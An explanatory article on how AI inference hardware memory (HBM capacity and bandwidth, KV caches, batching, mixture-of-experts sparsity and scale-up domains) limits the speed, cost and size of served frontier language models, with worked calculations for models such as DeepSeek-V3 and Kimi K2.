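# How the memory of AI inference hardware shapes frontier models and their safety

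## What does an AI chip's memory hold while a model is answering?

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a procedure for combining them with text to predict what comes next. Training sets the weights. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer people, and it runs in data centres on specialised chips, mostly NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units. These chips multiply and add extremely fast, but they have to fetch each weight from memory before multiplying by it, and memory that is both fast enough to keep up and large enough to hold a model is expensive and hard to make. Memory therefore limits the size of model that a company can offer to millions of people at a tolerable speed and price.

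### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose someone pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks where the break clause is. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model then handles the request in two phases. In the first phase, called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once. They then generate the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode, because each new token depends on all those before it.

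Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step that relates the token to earlier ones. This step computes two lists of numbers for each token, called a key and a value. The model matches later tokens against the key to determine how relevant this token is to them, and the value holds the information passed on to them. Keys and values do not change once computed, so the chips store them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. Prefill fills the cache with the keys and values for the whole prompt, and each decode step adds those for one more token.

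While a model is answering, fast memory holds the weights, which are fixed and the same for every user, and a KV cache for each conversation, which grows as the conversation does. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that at each decode step the GPU reads the weights and the conversation's entire cache, computes, and writes the new token's key and value back. A 500-token answer takes about 500 of these steps.

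During prefill, the chip applies each weight it fetches to thousands of prompt tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, and engineers call the phase compute-bound. Decode is memory-bound because the chip applies each fetched weight to only one token. Gschwind (2025), in *AI: It's All About Inference Now*, says the decode workload can involve one arithmetic operation or less per byte read, which leaves most of the chip's arithmetic units idle.

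The usual remedy is to process requests from many people together in a batch. The chips produce the next token for every request in the batch in the same step, so they read the weights only once per step. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, said in a 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that serving without batches can cost a thousand times as much. Each conversation has its own cache, though, so batching doesn't reduce the amount of cache data the chips must read for each one. According to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), attention during decode stays limited by memory bandwidth whatever the batch size.

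### High-bandwidth memory

The fast memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory dies stacked beside the processor, with more than a thousand wires running from each stack. Its capacity is the number of bytes it holds, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes it can deliver per second. A byte is eight bits, a gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes. The H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second by NVIDIA's specification, so reading all of its memory once takes about 24 milliseconds.

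Cheaper memory is plentiful but slow. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares a stack of the newest HBM generation, which holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB per second, with a standard server module, which holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB per second. The module stores more but takes about 32 times as long to deliver each byte. Manufacturers also can't surround the processor with HBM. Patel and colleagues explain that the stacks have to sit directly against the processor's edge, and two of the four edges have to carry the chip's other connections. Price is another obstacle. By Ma and Patterson's figures, a gigabyte of HBM cost 1.35 times as much in 2025 as in 2023, while ordinary memory had been getting cheaper until prices of every kind jumped in 2026.

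Since one chip's memory is too small for a large model, engineers divide the model among several chips. A scale-up domain is a group of chips linked closely enough to act almost as one large chip. For example, the eight H100 GPUs in a DGX H100 server have a total of 640 GB of HBM, and the links inside the server carry 900 GB per second between GPUs, according to NVIDIA. Newer racks join 72 GPUs the same way.

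### Total and active parameters

A dense model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, uses all its parameters (405 billion in this case) to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest part of most layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. Memory must hold all the model's parameters, known as its total parameters, but the amount of arithmetic for each token depends on the active parameters, which are the ones that process that token.

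DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by the model's developers (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), estimates that training it takes about 250 billion operations per token. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer parameters but takes nearly ten times as many operations per token, at 2,448 billion.

Sparsity here means total parameters divided by active parameters. It is 1 for a dense model and about 18 for DeepSeek-V3. Some writers instead divide the number of experts by the number used per token, which gives 32 for DeepSeek-V3 (256 experts, 8 used per token). That ratio is higher because it leaves out attention and other shared parts, which work on every token. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2-Base* lists one trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, a sparsity of about 31. Its successor, which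 Moonshot describes in *Kimi K3* (2026), has 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, a sparsity of about 27.

A low active parameter count reduces arithmetic at any batch size, but it reduces memory reads mainly when the chips serve one user at a time. With one conversation running, the chips need only the few experts that the router picks for the current token. Zhao and colleagues mention software that runs the whole of DeepSeek-V3 for one person at nearly 20 tokens per second, on a server costing about $10,000 with a single consumer GPU. In a batch, different tokens go to different experts. Kimi K2 uses 8 of its 384 experts per token. If the router's choices were even and independent, a batch of 100 tokens would use about 88% of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 256 would use more than 99%. A busy service thus reads nearly all the model's parameters at every step, while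 each expert processes only a small share of the batch. Sparse models therefore need large batches to keep the arithmetic units occupied, as the research group LMSYS notes in *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025).

### The size of a trillion parameters

A model's weights take up memory, in bytes, equal to the total number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. The number of active parameters does not affect this. Sixteen bits has long been a common format, and quantisation stores the weights less precisely, in eight bits or four.

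| Bits per parameter | Weights of a model with 1 trillion total parameters | Beside eight H100s (640 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | more than three servers' worth |
| 8 | 1 TB | more than one and a half |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | fits, with 140 GB to spare |

Real deployments match this arithmetic fairly closely. Moonshot released Kimi K2 with 8-bit weights, and vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide to running the model with the serving program vLLM, gives 16 H100-class GPUs as the minimum. At four bits, the model takes somewhat more memory than the ideal figure. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a manual from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, lists about 594 GB on disk for a later model of the same size, and about 640 GB of GPU memory to run it. Part of the excess comes from attention and some other components, which Moonshot leaves at higher precision, and part from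 the scaling factor that each group of 32 four-bit numbers needs. On those figures, the model fills an eight-H100 server before any user enters a prompt. The *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide* accordingly specifies eight H200s, a later chip with 141 GB each, for running the 4-bit model with full-length conversations.

The KV cache comes on top of the weights. For a standard transformer, the cache of one conversation takes

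KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Heads are parallel copies of the attention step within a layer, and the 2 stands for one key and one value. Gschwind prints the product without the 2, but real cache sizes require it. A batch's cache is the sum of the caches of all its conversations. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. At two bytes per number, that makes 516,096 bytes for every token, which matches the figure Zhao and colleagues report. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) notes that long inputs bring the total to tens of gigabytes. A conversation of 131,072 tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would need 68 GB, most of an H100's memory.

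The Kimi K2 models store something more compact. For each token and layer they keep 512 numbers, from which the model can recover the keys and values of all its heads, and another 64 that carry the token's position. The published architecture, which SemiAnalysis has compiled, has 61 layers and allows conversations of up to 262,144 tokens. At two bytes per number:

(512 + 64) × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes per token

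70,272 × 262,144 ≈ 18.4 GB for one conversation of full length

In the idealised 4-bit case, the 140 GB left over on eight H100s would hold seven such conversations, provided that the server stores each cache only once. In the ordinary arrangement, every GPU keeps its own copy of the cache. vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Thinking* records room for 715,072 tokens of cache in that arrangement on eight H200s, which have more memory than H100s. That is enough for fewer than three full-length conversations. When the GPUs split the cache among themselves, the same server has room for 5,721,088 tokens, or nearly 22 conversations. Most conversations are far shorter, and providers move the caches of idle ones to cheaper memory, so a real server has many more users than this. But a few people working through very long documents can take up as much memory as many people asking short questions.

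### Why training is easier on the hardware

Training needs more memory per parameter than inference. Besides the weights, the chips must hold the intermediate results of each layer, the gradients (the corrections to each weight) and the running statistics of the algorithm that applies them. But the speed of the links between chips matters less than in inference. A training step processes many tokens at once, as prefill does, so the chips do many calculations with each weight they fetch. They can exchange data in large blocks and keep calculating while the data is in transit. Nobody is waiting for the next word, so a few extra milliseconds per exchange matter little in a run that lasts weeks, if the chips stay busy.

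A model must run each token through every layer before it can start the next token. Where a layer's experts sit on different chips, those chips must exchange small messages at every layer for every token. Ma and Patterson point out that for frequent, small messages, the delay on each one matters more than the link's bandwidth. Zhao and colleagues calculated an upper limit on DeepSeek-V3's speed with one expert per chip. Over a data-centre network that moves 50 GB per second, communication takes at least 242 microseconds per layer, or 14.8 milliseconds for all 61 layers, so no user can receive more than about 67 tokens per second. At the 900 GB per second of a 72-GPU rack, the limit is about 1,200. Real services fall well short of these theoretical limits, but the calculation shows how much of a user's wait can come from communication between chips.

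Batch sizes are also more limited when a model is answering than during training. A developer can assemble a training batch of almost any size from stored text, up to the point where larger batches stop helping the model learn. A service can batch only the requests open at the same time, and each request's cache takes up memory.

A growing part of training now has the same memory needs as inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from graded results, and Patel and colleagues observe that much of this work consists of generating text, as inference does.

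Memory constraints do not explain every feature of today's models. Patel and colleagues argue that designers enlarge their models to fill whatever HBM a new chip brings, so memory is always the next bottleneck. The mixture-of-experts design does not fit that view well. It reduces the cost of training, but Ma and Patterson note that it makes inference harder because it expands the memory a model needs, and developers adopted it anyway. Training budgets and the supply of good text also shape models, and developers rarely publish the model sizes that would help outsiders tell these causes apart. Forecasting or governing AI through its hardware requires knowing which design choices follow from memory.

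## What sets the speed and cost of each generated token?

In each decode step, a chip can read from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the length of the step. Engineers call an estimate based on this limit a roofline, because it gives the best performance the hardware allows. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) starts with the simplest case, a dense model on a single chip, and adds complications one at a time.

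### One chip, one dense model

Suppose the model has N parameters of p bytes each, and the chip reads B bytes and performs C arithmetic operations per second. Each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per token, so producing the next token for a batch of b conversations takes 2Nb operations. If the conversations are short enough to ignore their caches:

step time = max( pN / B , 2Nb / C )

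chip time per token = step time / b

In a small batch, reading takes longer than arithmetic. An extra conversation is then free, since the step takes no longer and produces one more token. Once arithmetic takes longer than reading, each extra conversation lengthens the step in proportion, and the cost per token stops falling. The two times are equal when

pN / B = 2Nb / C, which gives b* = pC / (2B)

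N cancels out, so the best batch size doesn't depend on the size of the model. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and reads 3.3 TB per second, which makes b* about 300. With 8-bit numbers, p halves and C doubles, so b* stays the same.

Llama 3 70B takes up 70 GB at one byte per parameter. An H100 takes 21 milliseconds to read those weights, and it must read them again for each token in a conversation, so no user can receive more than about 47 tokens per second. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour, a million tokens would cost about $11.80 with one conversation running and 4 cents with 300 running at once, if the caches took up no room.

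### Why adding chips stops helping

Several chips can each read a share of the weights at the same time, which shortens the step. But each chip then has only part of the result of every matrix multiplication, and the chips must add their parts together before the next multiplication can start. Erdil counts four of these exchanges per layer. Each takes about 2 microseconds times (√n − 1), where n is the number of chips. The step becomes

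step time = 8 µs × layers × (√n − 1) + max( pN / (nB) , 2Nb / (nC) )

More chips reduce the reading time but increase the communication time. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, with a batch no larger than b*, the formula gives:

| Chips | Reading | Communication | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 |

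Generation is fastest with n = (pN / (4 µs × layers × B))^(2/3) chips, which is 26 here. Using a hundred chips is hardly faster than using eight. At the optimum, the step time grows roughly with the cube root of the reading time, so doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the step by only about 20%. Larger models also tend to have more layers, and Erdil derives a rule of thumb that a dense model's speed falls with the square root of its size. Google's published best times for its PaLM models fit this rule fairly well. They are 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for the models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

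Erdil concludes that for short conversations, delays between chips limit speed more than memory bandwidth does. Bandwidth matters more in long conversations because the chips must also read large caches. The 2025 paper *LIMINAL* finds that four times the bandwidth would make Llama 405B about three times as fast with 128,000 tokens of context, whereas Erdil's cube-root rule would predict only 1.6 times.

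The two studies also differ widely on top speed. *LIMINAL* finds that Llama 405B levels off at about 750 tokens per second per user on current HBM, while Erdil's full calculation gives a maximum of 122 on H100s. Newer chips account for some of the difference. Erdil also assumes about 11 microseconds of unavoidable overhead for each matrix multiplication and the exchange after it. In *Serving Intelligence*, a set of NVIDIA slides, Sankaralingam shows that such synchronisation delays dominate once bandwidth is high, and treats much shorter delays as feasible.

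### Sparse models and the time to read all of HBM

A busy service reads all of a sparse model's parameters at each step but does arithmetic with only the active ones. Including the caches, and taking B and C for all the chips together:

step time = max( (p × total parameters + b × cache per conversation) / B , 2b × active parameters / C )

If we ignore the caches, the two times are equal at a batch size of b* = pC / (2B) × sparsity. In the lecture for Patel's podcast, Pope puts the hardware term, pC / (2B), at about 300 and says it has stayed fairly stable across chip generations. This gives a batch of about 300 times the sparsity, though Pope adds that operators often double or triple it because real chips fall short of their rated speeds. Pope's example assumes that DeepSeek uses 32 of its 256 experts per token, which gives a batch of 2,400. DeepSeek-V3 actually uses 8, and its sparsity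 of 18 gives a batch of about 5,400.

Memory capacity limits the batch size. An operator who fills the HBM with weights and caches has to read all of it at each step, which takes a time equal to the capacity divided by the bandwidth. Pope's rule of thumb is 20 milliseconds, or about 15 for NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which have 288 GB and read about 20 TB per second. But an H100 takes 24 milliseconds, and the GPUs in a GB300 rack, which also have 288 GB but read only 8 TB per second, take 36.

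A longer step gains nothing. In twice the time the chips could read all their memory twice, but a step needs each weight and cache entry only once. The operator could use the extra time only by adding conversations, and there is no memory left for their caches. If arithmetic is the bottleneck instead, a larger batch lengthens the step in proportion, so the chip time per token stays the same. Pope concludes that a "slow mode" could not be much cheaper than ordinary service. Measurements of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion total parameters, 49 billion active) support this. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, increasing the time per token from 57 to 78 milliseconds raised each GPU's output by only 8%.

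Shorter steps leave part of the memory unused. Erdil points out that on an H100, extra capacity would make no difference above about 41 tokens per second, because the chip could not read the additional memory in time. Capacity therefore limits how cheaply a company can offer slow service, while bandwidth and communication delays limit fast service.

The traffic needed to fill a batch is large but not prohibitive. Pope estimates that a system running 2,000 conversations at once produces about 128,000 tokens per second, roughly a thousandth of the worldwide traffic Google has announced for Gemini.

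### DeepSeek-R1 on a 72-GPU rack

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, so it has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. Each GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 rack has 192 GB of HBM, reads 8 TB per second and performs 10^16 four-bit operations per second. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of each GPU at $2.21 an hour. The rack has 13.8 TB of memory and 576 TB per second of bandwidth, and costs 4.4 cents per second.

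At four bits per parameter, the weights take up 336 GB. The cache takes 35,136 bytes per token at one byte per number, according to LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026). Suppose the rack serves 5,760 conversations, or 80 per GPU, which is close to b* for this model and rack, and each conversation is 8,000 tokens long.

- Reading the weights: 336 GB / 576 TB per second = 0.58 ms
- Reading the caches: 5,760 × 8,000 × 35,136 bytes / 576 TB per second = 2.81 ms
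- Arithmetic: 2 × 37 billion × 5,760 / (7.2 × 10^17) = 0.59 ms
- Step time: 0.58 + 2.81 = 3.39 ms, since reading takes longer than arithmetic
- Speed for each user: 1 / 3.39 ms = 295 tokens per second
- Output of the rack: 5,760 / 3.39 ms = 1.7 million tokens per second
- Cost: 4.4 cents / 1.7 million tokens = 2.6 cents per million tokens

The caches already account for most of the step. Other lengths of conversation give:

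| Tokens per conversation | Conversations | Reading caches | Step | Tokens per second per user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,760 | 0.35 ms | 0.93 ms | 1,071 | $0.007 |
| 8,000 | 5,760 | 2.8 ms | 3.4 ms | 295 | $0.026 |
| 32,000 | 5,760 | 11.2 ms | 11.8 ms | 85 | $0.09 |
| 128,000 | 2,999 (memory full) | 23.4 ms | 24 ms | 42 | $0.35 |

Cache reads overtake both weight reads and arithmetic at a context of about 1,700 tokens. Beyond that length, increasing the batch size can't make arithmetic the bottleneck, because cache reads grow with the batch as fast as arithmetic does. DeepSeek's cache is unusually compact. Erdil calculates that Mistral Large 2, a dense model with a more conventional cache, must read 36 GB for every token it generates at a context of 100,000 tokens. On rented H100s, those reads alone cost about $6 per million tokens.

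The high speeds in the table are unrealistic because the calculation leaves out delays. Erdil's delay of 11 microseconds, incurred four times in each of 61 layers, would add 2.6 milliseconds to every step. This would reduce the speed at 1,000 tokens of context from 1,071 to about 280 tokens per second, but would make little difference at 128,000.

Measurements show the same pattern. LMSYS served DeepSeek-R1 on a GB300 rack with prompts of 128,000 tokens and room for 36 conversations per GPU. Reading the weights and the conversations' caches should take about 26.5 milliseconds per step, which limits each user to 38 tokens per second. At peak output each user received 23, about 60% of the limit. The gap was much wider with short prompts. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) reports 13,386 tokens per second per GPU, with 1,408 conversations on each GPU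 and 2,000-token prompts. At that rate each step took 105 milliseconds, though the memory reads should take only about 13.

Part of the gap comes from work that the simple formula leaves out. The GPUs have to send tokens to the experts and back, and that traffic grows with the batch. DeepSeek's attention method also saves memory by doing more arithmetic, and Erdil says this arithmetic often becomes the bottleneck once the context reaches about 10,000 tokens.

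Software also affects speed and cost. PyTorch, an open-source software project, reports that output per GPU for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 racks rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second between April and June 2026, at the same speed for each user. The later setup included multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so one read of the weights can yield more than one token. A roofline is therefore a poor guide to a service's performance in its first months, though it shows how much room is left for improvement.

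### Choosing between speed and cost

An operator can give each user faster service by running smaller batches, but then fewer users share the cost of reading the weights. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* measured this on coding tasks. The costs cover input and output tokens together:

| Tokens per second per user | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,234 | $0.083 |
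| 50 | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| 100 | 2,273 | $0.23 |
| 150 | 1,247 | $0.41 |

Tokens can become far more expensive when each user is served faster. In SemiAnalysis's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB200 racks, a million tokens cost 7 cents at 15 tokens per second per user, and $18.72 when a single conversation had 16 GPUs to itself and ran at 74 tokens per second. Most of the saving comes from the first small reduction in speed. Sankaralingam estimates that running 5 to 10% below top speed makes a system at least five times as efficient.

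How much cost operators accept for faster tokens depends on what customers will pay for. Erdil assumes that a token's value rises as a power of the speed at which it is generated, and looks for the setup that gives the most value per dollar. For DeepSeek-V3 on H100s, that setup uses 54 GPUs and a batch of 247, producing 116 tokens per second per user at $1.10 per million tokens. Pope's rule gives a batch about 20 times larger because it minimises cost alone.

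Erdil compared the equations with providers' speeds and prices in 2024. The fastest provider using NVIDIA chips served Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents per million. Erdil judged that both speeds were within a factor of two of what was attainable, and that both prices were less than twice the cost of renting the GPUs.

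The full version of the calculation, which includes more sources of delay, did worse at first. The leading provider of Llama 3 70B was faster than the calculated limit, even with 8-bit weights. Erdil attributes the gap to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. This can halve the time per token, enough to close the gap. Erdil concedes that better communication software could also explain it. Although Erdil describes the framework as free of fitted factors, he chose the assumed preference for speed to match the providers' data. The comparison is therefore good evidence for the limits on speed and cost, but weaker evidence for the batch sizes that providers use.

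### What API prices reveal

Closed-model companies publish what they charge developers for API access, but not their batch sizes or cache designs. Pope argues that competition keeps these prices near cost, so outsiders can use them to infer something about the undisclosed designs.

The most convincing case is the gap between input and output prices. Pope recalls output tokens costing three to five times as much as input tokens, and infers that decode spends far longer on memory reads than on arithmetic. Erdil reached a similar ratio from hardware utilization. Decode uses about 17% of an H100's arithmetic capacity in one typical setup and prefill probably uses 50% or more, so output should cost about three times as much as input, which roughly matched OpenAI's prices for GPT-4o.

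Patel mentions coding services whose fast modes charge six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. Pope attributes the higher price mainly to smaller batches. But the cost of a 2.5-fold increase in speed depends heavily on the starting point. For Kimi K3, going from 30 to 75 tokens per second doubles the cost. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a GB300 rack, going from 20 to 50 multiplies it by about 20, according to SemiAnalysis's measurements, which are rather sparse in that range. A sixfold price is consistent with Pope's explanation, but the batch size can't be inferred from it.

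Pope's inference from long-context prices is bolder. Google charges 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when the context exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope assumes that cache reads begin to take longer than arithmetic at about that length, and guesses that the model has 100 billion active parameters. The batch size cancels out:

cache per token = active parameters / (300 × context length) = 100 billion / (300 × 200,000) ≈ 1,700 bytes

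DeepSeek-R1's cache is about 20 times larger. Pope considers the result plausible, if a little small, and designers have ways to make caches that compact. But the result depends directly on the guessed number of active parameters, and Google may have chosen 200,000 because it is a round number.

Prices for stored caches give a rougher clue. Some companies let customers pay to keep a prompt's cache for five minutes or for an hour. Pope reasons that data is cheapest to keep in a memory that takes about as long to read in full as the data will be stored. Reading all of HBM takes milliseconds, flash storage perhaps a minute and spinning disks about an hour, so Pope suspects that the five-minute option uses flash and the one-hour option uses disk.

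All these inferences are weaker if prices are well above cost, and for at least one model they seem to be. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, gives the price of Kimi K3.1 Pro as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The model has the same number of parameters as Kimi K3, which SemiAnalysis found would cost about 11 cents per million tokens to serve at 50 tokens per second. Even the input price is 18 times that. The 11-cent figure is for a fully occupied rack, and Moonshot also has to pay for training and staff, so the gap isn't all profit. But the gap shows that the ratio between two of a company's prices is better evidence about its hardware than the prices themselves.

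## How large a model can one rack, or several, serve?

The links between scale-up domains are much slower than the links inside them, so the size of the domain affects how large a model a company can serve at a tolerable speed.

### Why experts need fast links

Operators of mixture-of-experts models usually put different experts on different GPUs, an arrangement called expert parallelism. In the lecture for Patel's podcast, Pope gives the example of DeepSeek-V3 on a 72-GPU rack. Each of 64 GPUs holds four of a layer's 256 experts, and Pope leaves out the other eight GPUs to keep the division even.

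A token's eight experts can be on any of the GPUs. The GPU that holds the token sends a copy to each expert, and the experts send their results back. All the GPUs do this at once for their own tokens, so each must reach every other quickly. Engineers call this traffic all-to-all, and it happens in nearly every layer.

NVIDIA's racks suit this traffic well. Every GPU connects to switches in the middle of the rack and can reach any other GPU in the rack through one of them. Data leaving the rack takes a longer route, through a network card, a switch at the top of the rack and perhaps another switch for the whole data centre. Pope says this route typically has about an eighth of the bandwidth of the connections inside the rack.

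Published specifications roughly confirm that ratio for NVIDIA. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* lists 900 GB per second for each GPU inside the rack and 800 gigabits (100 GB) per second through a network card. The gap is much wider for Amazon's Trainium3 chips. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) reports that each chip can send 1.2 TB per second within its domain, but that in most racks it will have only 25 GB per second to the outside.

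If a layer's experts occupied two racks, about half the traffic would have to cross between them. The links between racks are an eighth as fast, so sending that half would take four times as long as sending all the traffic inside one rack. Pope therefore says that one rack limits the size of an expert layer. Pope's general rule is that the cost of computation limits a model's active parameters and the size of the scale-up domain limits its total parameters.

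Manufacturers can't easily enlarge the domain. More GPUs need more cables in the same space, cables can bend only so far, and modern racks are already close to their limits for weight, power and cooling. Pope says that NVIDIA moved from 8 GPUs to 72 mostly by deciding to build whole racks instead of trays, but that going much further requires a new, more difficult rack design. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, notes that NVIDIA has not addressed rumours that its 144-GPU rack has been delayed from 2027 to 2028.

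### Scale-up domains compared

| Domain | Chips | HBM | Bandwidth | Time to read all HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 server | 8 | 0.64 TB | 27 TB/s | 24 ms |
| NVIDIA H200 server | 8 | 1.13 TB | 38 TB/s | 29 ms |
| NVIDIA GB200 rack | 72 | 13.8 TB | 576 TB/s | 24 ms |
| NVIDIA GB300 rack | 72 | 20.0 TB | 576 TB/s | 35 ms |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 20.7 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 15 ms |
| Amazon Trainium2, two racks | 64 | 6.1 TB | 187 TB/s | 33 ms |
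| Amazon Trainium3, two racks | 144 | 20.7 TB | 708 TB/s | 29 ms |
| AMD Helios rack | 72 | 31 TB | 1,400 TB/s | 22 ms |
| Google Ironwood TPU pod | 9,216 | 1,770 TB | 68,000 TB/s | 26 ms |

The GB300 row uses SemiAnalysis's figure for usable memory, 278 of each GPU's 288 GB. The Trainium bandwidths are derived from the memory speeds that Patel, Nishball and Chu report, and the AMD and Google figures come from the companies themselves.

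Google's pod is by far the largest domain, but its 9,216 chips are not linked as closely as the GPUs in a rack. Each TPU connects directly to only six neighbours, and data for distant chips has to pass through others. Amazon arranged Trainium2 in a similar grid. Patel, Nishball and Chu explain that it added switches to Trainium3 because switched domains perform better and cost less for mixture-of-experts models. They also report that most Trainium2 chips go into the 64-chip domain rather than the simpler 16-chip one. Anthropic accounts for most of the demand, and its models need the larger domain for inference. So at least one leading developer has chosen hardware partly for the size of its domain.

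NVIDIA first advertised 22 TB per second of memory bandwidth per Rubin GPU, but its current specification lists 19.2, a cut of 13%. TecStudio's *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026) quotes a company statement that the earlier figures were preliminary targets and the new ones are what the system sustains in volume production. In February, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) had already predicted about 20 TB per second in *Vera Rubin*, because memory makers were struggling to reach the speeds NVIDIA wanted, which were well above the industry standard.

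NVIDIA also reduced each GPU's bandwidth to the other GPUs in the rack from 3.6 to 3 TB per second. It cut the specifications of the eight-GPU Rubin server more than those of the rack. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) reports that the server's total memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB per second and its memory from 2.3 to 2 TB.

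### Spreading layers over several racks

A company can still serve a model that is too large for one domain. It can build a pipeline, in which the first domain holds the first group of layers, the next domain holds the next group, and so on. Each token then crosses a slow link only once per domain, while inside each domain it goes to several experts in every layer. Pope compares the time that the two kinds of traffic take:

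time on links inside racks / time on links between racks = 2 × experts per token × layers per rack / 8

The 2 stands for sending each token out and its result back, and the 8 is how many times more bandwidth the fast links have than the slow ones. As long as the ratio is above 1, the slow links aren't the bottleneck. With eight experts per token, the ratio is 2 even if each rack holds a single layer. For DeepSeek-V3 split over two racks, it would be about 60.

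To keep all the racks busy, the operator runs as many batches as there are racks. While the second rack works on one batch, the first works on another. This reduces the weights that each rack has to hold, but not the caches. With s racks, each rack stores the caches of only 1/s of the layers, but for s times as many conversations:

memory needed per rack = weights / s + caches of one batch

A pipeline also doesn't make the model faster. A token passes through the racks one after another, so only one rack is reading weights for it at any moment. Chips in a single larger domain could all read at once. Pope concludes that pipelining solves the capacity problem and that larger domains help with bandwidth.

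Pipelines have other drawbacks. Each crossing between racks adds a delay, which Pope guesses is a few milliseconds, though he warns that he could be off by a factor of ten. Patel mentions an engineer's objection that pipelines restrict model design. In some Kimi models, for instance, a layer draws on the outputs of several earlier layers, which may be on another rack. Pope says operators don't use pipelines much for inference, since a trillion-parameter model fits easily in one current rack.

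### A bound on total parameters

One calculation used in forecasts of model size assumes that each user should receive 80 tokens per second, and that multi-token prediction lets the model produce three tokens in each pass through its layers. Weights, stored at four bits per parameter, take up half the HBM, and caches take up the rest. The calculation counts only the time the chips spend reading memory, and assumes that each layer's experts stay within one domain.

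For GB200 racks, it goes as follows:

1. At 80 tokens per second and three tokens per pass, a pass can take at most 3 / 80 = 37.5 ms.
2. A rack takes 24 ms to read all its HBM, so it takes 12 ms to read the half that holds weights. With s racks in the pipeline, the weights take 12 × s ms.
3. The other half holds the caches of s batches, but a rack reads only those of the batch it is working on. That takes 12 / s ms in each rack, or 12 ms over the whole pipeline.
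4. The total, 12 × s + 12 ms, must not exceed 37.5 ms. The pipeline can therefore have at most two racks.
5. Two racks have 27.6 TB of HBM. Half of it, 13.8 TB, holds weights at half a byte per parameter, which makes about 27 trillion parameters.

An H100 server also takes 24 ms to read its HBM, so the limit is again two domains. Two servers have 1.28 TB of HBM, which leaves 0.64 TB for weights, or about 1.3 trillion parameters. The same method gives a limit of one rack for GB300, or 20 trillion parameters, and four racks for Rubin, or 83 trillion.

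The GB300 rack has a lower limit than the GB200, even though it has more memory and the same bandwidth. This is partly because the calculation rounds down to whole racks. The rest of the difference comes from the assumption about caches.

### Why bandwidth matters more than capacity

Let T be the time allowed per pass, W the bandwidth of one domain and M its memory capacity. With s domains, the weights take up s × M/2 bytes. The pass has to read all of those, plus M/2 bytes of caches:

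(weights + M/2) / W ≤ T

weights ≤ T × W − M/2

Apart from rounding, the limit rises with bandwidth and falls with capacity. Capacity has this effect only because the calculation assumes that caches always fill half the memory, and larger caches take longer to read. An operator could instead choose how much cache to keep. If the caches of one batch take up C bytes, the limit becomes

weights ≤ T × W − C

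number of domains = weights / (M − C)

The first line is the step-time formula for a busy service, solved for the weights, where W is the bandwidth of a single domain. Capacity no longer affects the size of the model, only the number of domains needed to hold it. With 6.9 TB of caches per batch, GB200 and GB300 racks can both serve 14.7 TB of weights, or 29 trillion parameters. A model that size would need slightly more than two GB200 racks or slightly more than one GB300 rack.

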